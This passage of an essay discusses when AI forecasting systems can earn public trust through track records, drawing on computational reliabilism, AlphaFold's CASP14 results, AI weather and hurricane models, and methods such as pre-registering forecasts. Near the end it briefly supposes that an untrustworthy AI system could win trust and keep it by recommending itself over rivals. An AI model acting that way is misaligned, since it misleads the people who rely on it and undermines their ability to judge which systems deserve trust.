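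One example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. Such a ban would burden people and companies that want to use those models, and they could reasonably ask why it was needed. If the government could answer only that a good forecaster thought the models were dangerous, the people affected would have no reasoning to examine or dispute.

The objection doesn't apply to the importer, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts can help private decision-makers. They also accept that a forecaster who has predicted AI milestones well is more likely to predict them well in future, and they demand less explanation for low-stakes policies. Their objection is therefore strongest when the stakes are high and the forecaster's record covers events very different from the one being forecast.

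Computational reliabilism holds that people can be justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, even if nobody can follow each step. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out this view in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which is about computer simulations. A track record of success and failure is only one of the four kinds of evidence for reliability they list. The others are tests of the software and its results, checks that small changes don't upset the results, and expert knowledge.

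Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this view to medical AI in 2021. They argued that doctors can be justified in trusting the output of a reliable system without understanding how it works, but that this isn't enough to justify acting on the output, because a doctor still has to consider what would be good for the patient. Computational reliabilism is therefore compatible with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Someone could believe an AI's forecast because of its record and still think a government needs further reasons before banning something.

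One of the critics, Thomas Grote, replied in the same year that medical systems also need to detect when their predictions are uncertain. A doctor who has only an overall success rate can't tell whether today's patient is one of the cases the system gets wrong. Luigi Scorzato argued in 2024 that deep neural networks depend on such complex assumptions that their reliability is hard to estimate. Both criticisms matter most for unfamiliar cases. People can measure a system's reliability directly when they have thousands of similar cases, however complex the system is.

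In such cases, a record can also be a public reason. A government that orders an evacuation before a hurricane doesn't expect residents to follow the equations behind the forecast. But residents and the government's opponents can look up how far off earlier forecasts of storm paths were. This partly answers the legitimacy objection, as long as the record is public and covers similar storms.

A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its forecast, and people tend to find longer explanations more convincing whether or not the answer is right. A rule that governments may use only well-explained forecasts could therefore favour persuasive systems over accurate ones. Explanations are more useful for showing why a record should carry over to a new case. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small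 impacts, and a model relating impact energy to frequency lets them estimate the risk of a large one. The estimate would be much less convincing if it rested on the observations or the model alone.

An accurate forecast can also be insufficient because it is about the wrong question. Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, describes a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so they wouldn't have known what to build even if their forecast was perfect.

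### Doubters who changed their minds

Records have sometimes persuaded experts who doubted that AI could do their work. Since 1994, biologists have run a contest called CASP, in which teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out or are about to work out, but haven't published. Assessors score the entries without knowing which team made them.

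In the 2020 contest, CASP14, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. The organisers regard about 90 as comparable to laboratory results. The results were so good that some organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated, according to a report in *Science* that November. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, therefore gave AlphaFold a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out for ten years. His team used AlphaFold's prediction to make sense of its old X-ray data within half an hour. Lupas concluded that DeepMind couldn't have cheated, because nobody had known the structure.

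Lupas's single question made cheating a much less likely explanation for AlphaFold's results. Another hundred successes on ordinary contest proteins might not have done so, since any way of cheating could have worked on those too.

Weather forecasters had more reason to be cautious, because early claims for AI rested on tests on past weather data. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model had outperformed the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures in such tests. The centre began running several companies' AI models itself and publishing their forecasts beside its own. It then built its own AI model and put it into operation on 25 February 2025. It reported that this model was up to 20% better than its physics-based model on some measures. The centre kept the physics-based model running, and the AI model still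 depends on the older system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

The US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind on an experimental cyclone model in June 2025. According to preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, the model's five-day forecasts of Atlantic storms' positions that season were off by an average of about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main US model. The difference is large, but there were only 13 named storms, and forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together. The US model also had a poor season, so it was easy to beat.

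The center's forecasters relied on the new model cautiously. In late October, while Hurricane Melissa was south of Haiti, the forecaster Philippe Papin noted publicly that about 40 of 50 runs of Google's model showed the storm reaching Category 5, the highest category. He wasn't yet ready to forecast that strength, but he did predict unusually rapid strengthening. Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm on 28 October. That December the US weather service put its own AI models into operation, but acknowledged that the first version was worse at predicting tropical cyclone intensity. Forecasters could accept that version for some purposes and not others because they scored it separately for each one.

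In these cases the doubters already accepted scoring as a way to judge predictions. They doubted that a new type of system would score well, and they could run the test themselves. So the cases are weaker evidence that a record can persuade someone who rejects scoring.

Governments have been much slower to adopt human judgmental forecasting, in which people put probabilities on political and economic events. American intelligence agencies opened an internal prediction market in 2010 but closed it in 2020. They also funded the tournaments of 2011 to 2015 in which Philip Tetlock's team identified superforecasters, but policymakers still rarely use such forecasts.

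Finnveden, in his essay for Forethought, guesses that assigning probabilities and keeping score is useful, but not useful enough for an outsider to easily outcompete a professional with years of experience. Professions also change their habits slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because people are already used to measuring AI with numbers and because AI will have other advantages over human experts.

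Alexander puts more weight on the inconvenience of hiring superforecasters. Few people have heard of them, whereas a well-known AI that everyone could use could earn a reputation like Nate Silver's. But he is pessimistic about government. In Astral Codex Ten he observes that many policies survive although no honest expert supports them, so one more expert's opposition may not matter. He also sees people post false claims online that a chatbot would have corrected in a moment. He mainly hopes that years of good predictions will make people more willing to rely on AI judgement.

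If inconvenience is the main obstacle, easily produced AI forecasts should remove most of it, but they won't help if politicians don't want unwelcome forecasts. The weather cases suggest that another obstacle is having no record of one's own to compare with the AI's. The European centre could see that the AI was better because it had scored its own forecasts for decades, but a ministry that has never scored its officials' predictions can't make that comparison.

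### Records an opponent could accept

People doubt for different reasons, so it makes sense to ask them what would change their minds before collecting the evidence. Finnveden proposes surveying officials, AI researchers and voters of different parties, but warns that people may not know how they would react to a situation they can only imagine.

If the partner suspects that the supplier invented its forecasts afterwards, the supplier can publish them in advance. A supplier that doesn't want to give its forecasts away can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that wouldn't match if anyone later changed the contents. But publishing in advance doesn't prevent a supplier from showing only its successes. If it secretly prepared 1,024 different files of yes-or-no guesses to the same ten questions, one of them would be certain to be perfect. Harford says that Roger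 Babson, an early economic forecaster, succeeded by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. The supplier should therefore register every forecast in one public place, including those that turn out to be wrong.

If the partner distrusts the scorer, adding a second one can help. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that when independent witnesses agree, they can regain credibility they lost by reporting something improbable. Suppose the partner thinks each of two scorers has a 10% chance of falsifying the results. If each would cheat independently of the other, the chance that both would is 1%, and a long perfect record could raise his confidence in the system to 83%. If the second would cheat half the time when the first does, the chance that both would is 5%, and no record could raise his confidence above 50%.

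Scorers with opposing loyalties are less likely to cheat in the same direction. Finnveden therefore suggests that institutions with different political affiliations should check the same AI, or should each train their own and see whether the results converge. If two rival parties agree on whether a government kept its promise, that is more convincing than agreement among ten scorers from one party. Convergence would be less convincing if the AIs were trained on much the same text.

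The partner might instead suspect that the supplier chose easy questions or gave the test questions special treatment. If so, he should choose the questions himself, as Lupas did. Jaynes faced similar doubts when he and a colleague developed a better way to analyse signals from magnetic resonance experiments. He thought scientists would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but the improvement was far larger and at first they didn't believe it. He overcame their doubts partly by giving away the software so they could try it on their own data.

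A hostile questioner could make this test useless by asking only about coin flips, which nobody can predict. To prevent that, the partner should also forecast the answers himself, or name a rival whose forecasts he trusts. He should mix his questions in with ordinary ones so that the supplier can't tell which are tests. He would still need a couple of hundred test questions to detect a modest lead in accuracy.

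The partner may have a more basic objection, that nobody can assign a probability to an election. He can keep that view and still use the record if he treats "11%" as a label and counts how often events with that label happened. Suppose 22 of 200 did, and ordering early whenever the label was above 8% would have saved money over those 200 decisions. Then he has a reason to follow the rule, whatever he thinks the number means. He would, however, have to accept that the next election is similar enough to the earlier events.

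People may also accept a method in general and then reject it when it goes against them, as Alexander did with the treaty forecast. Finnveden proposes getting them to commit to it before anyone knows which side an AI will favour. Then people who believe they are right should expect an accurate method to support them, so they have less reason to oppose it. The importer and her partner could agree now to follow the system's forecast on Smith's successor if it beats the polling average on the next 200 election questions. Political parties could do the same with forecasts of unemployment or public debt.

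Work on track records needs to start early, because they take years to build and people are already forming opinions about which AIs to trust. Forethought warns that a system that doesn't deserve trust could win it first and keep it, especially if it recommends itself over its rivals. Forethought proposes open records that anyone can audit, so that people can use them to settle later disputes about which system deserved trust.

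Even a formal commitment can fail if a government is free to ignore it. Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 so that official economic forecasts would no longer come from ministers, and the office publishes regular reviews of its own errors. In September 2022 a new government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the office, which had offered to prepare one. A stronger commitment would require the office to publish a forecast whether or not ministers asked for one.
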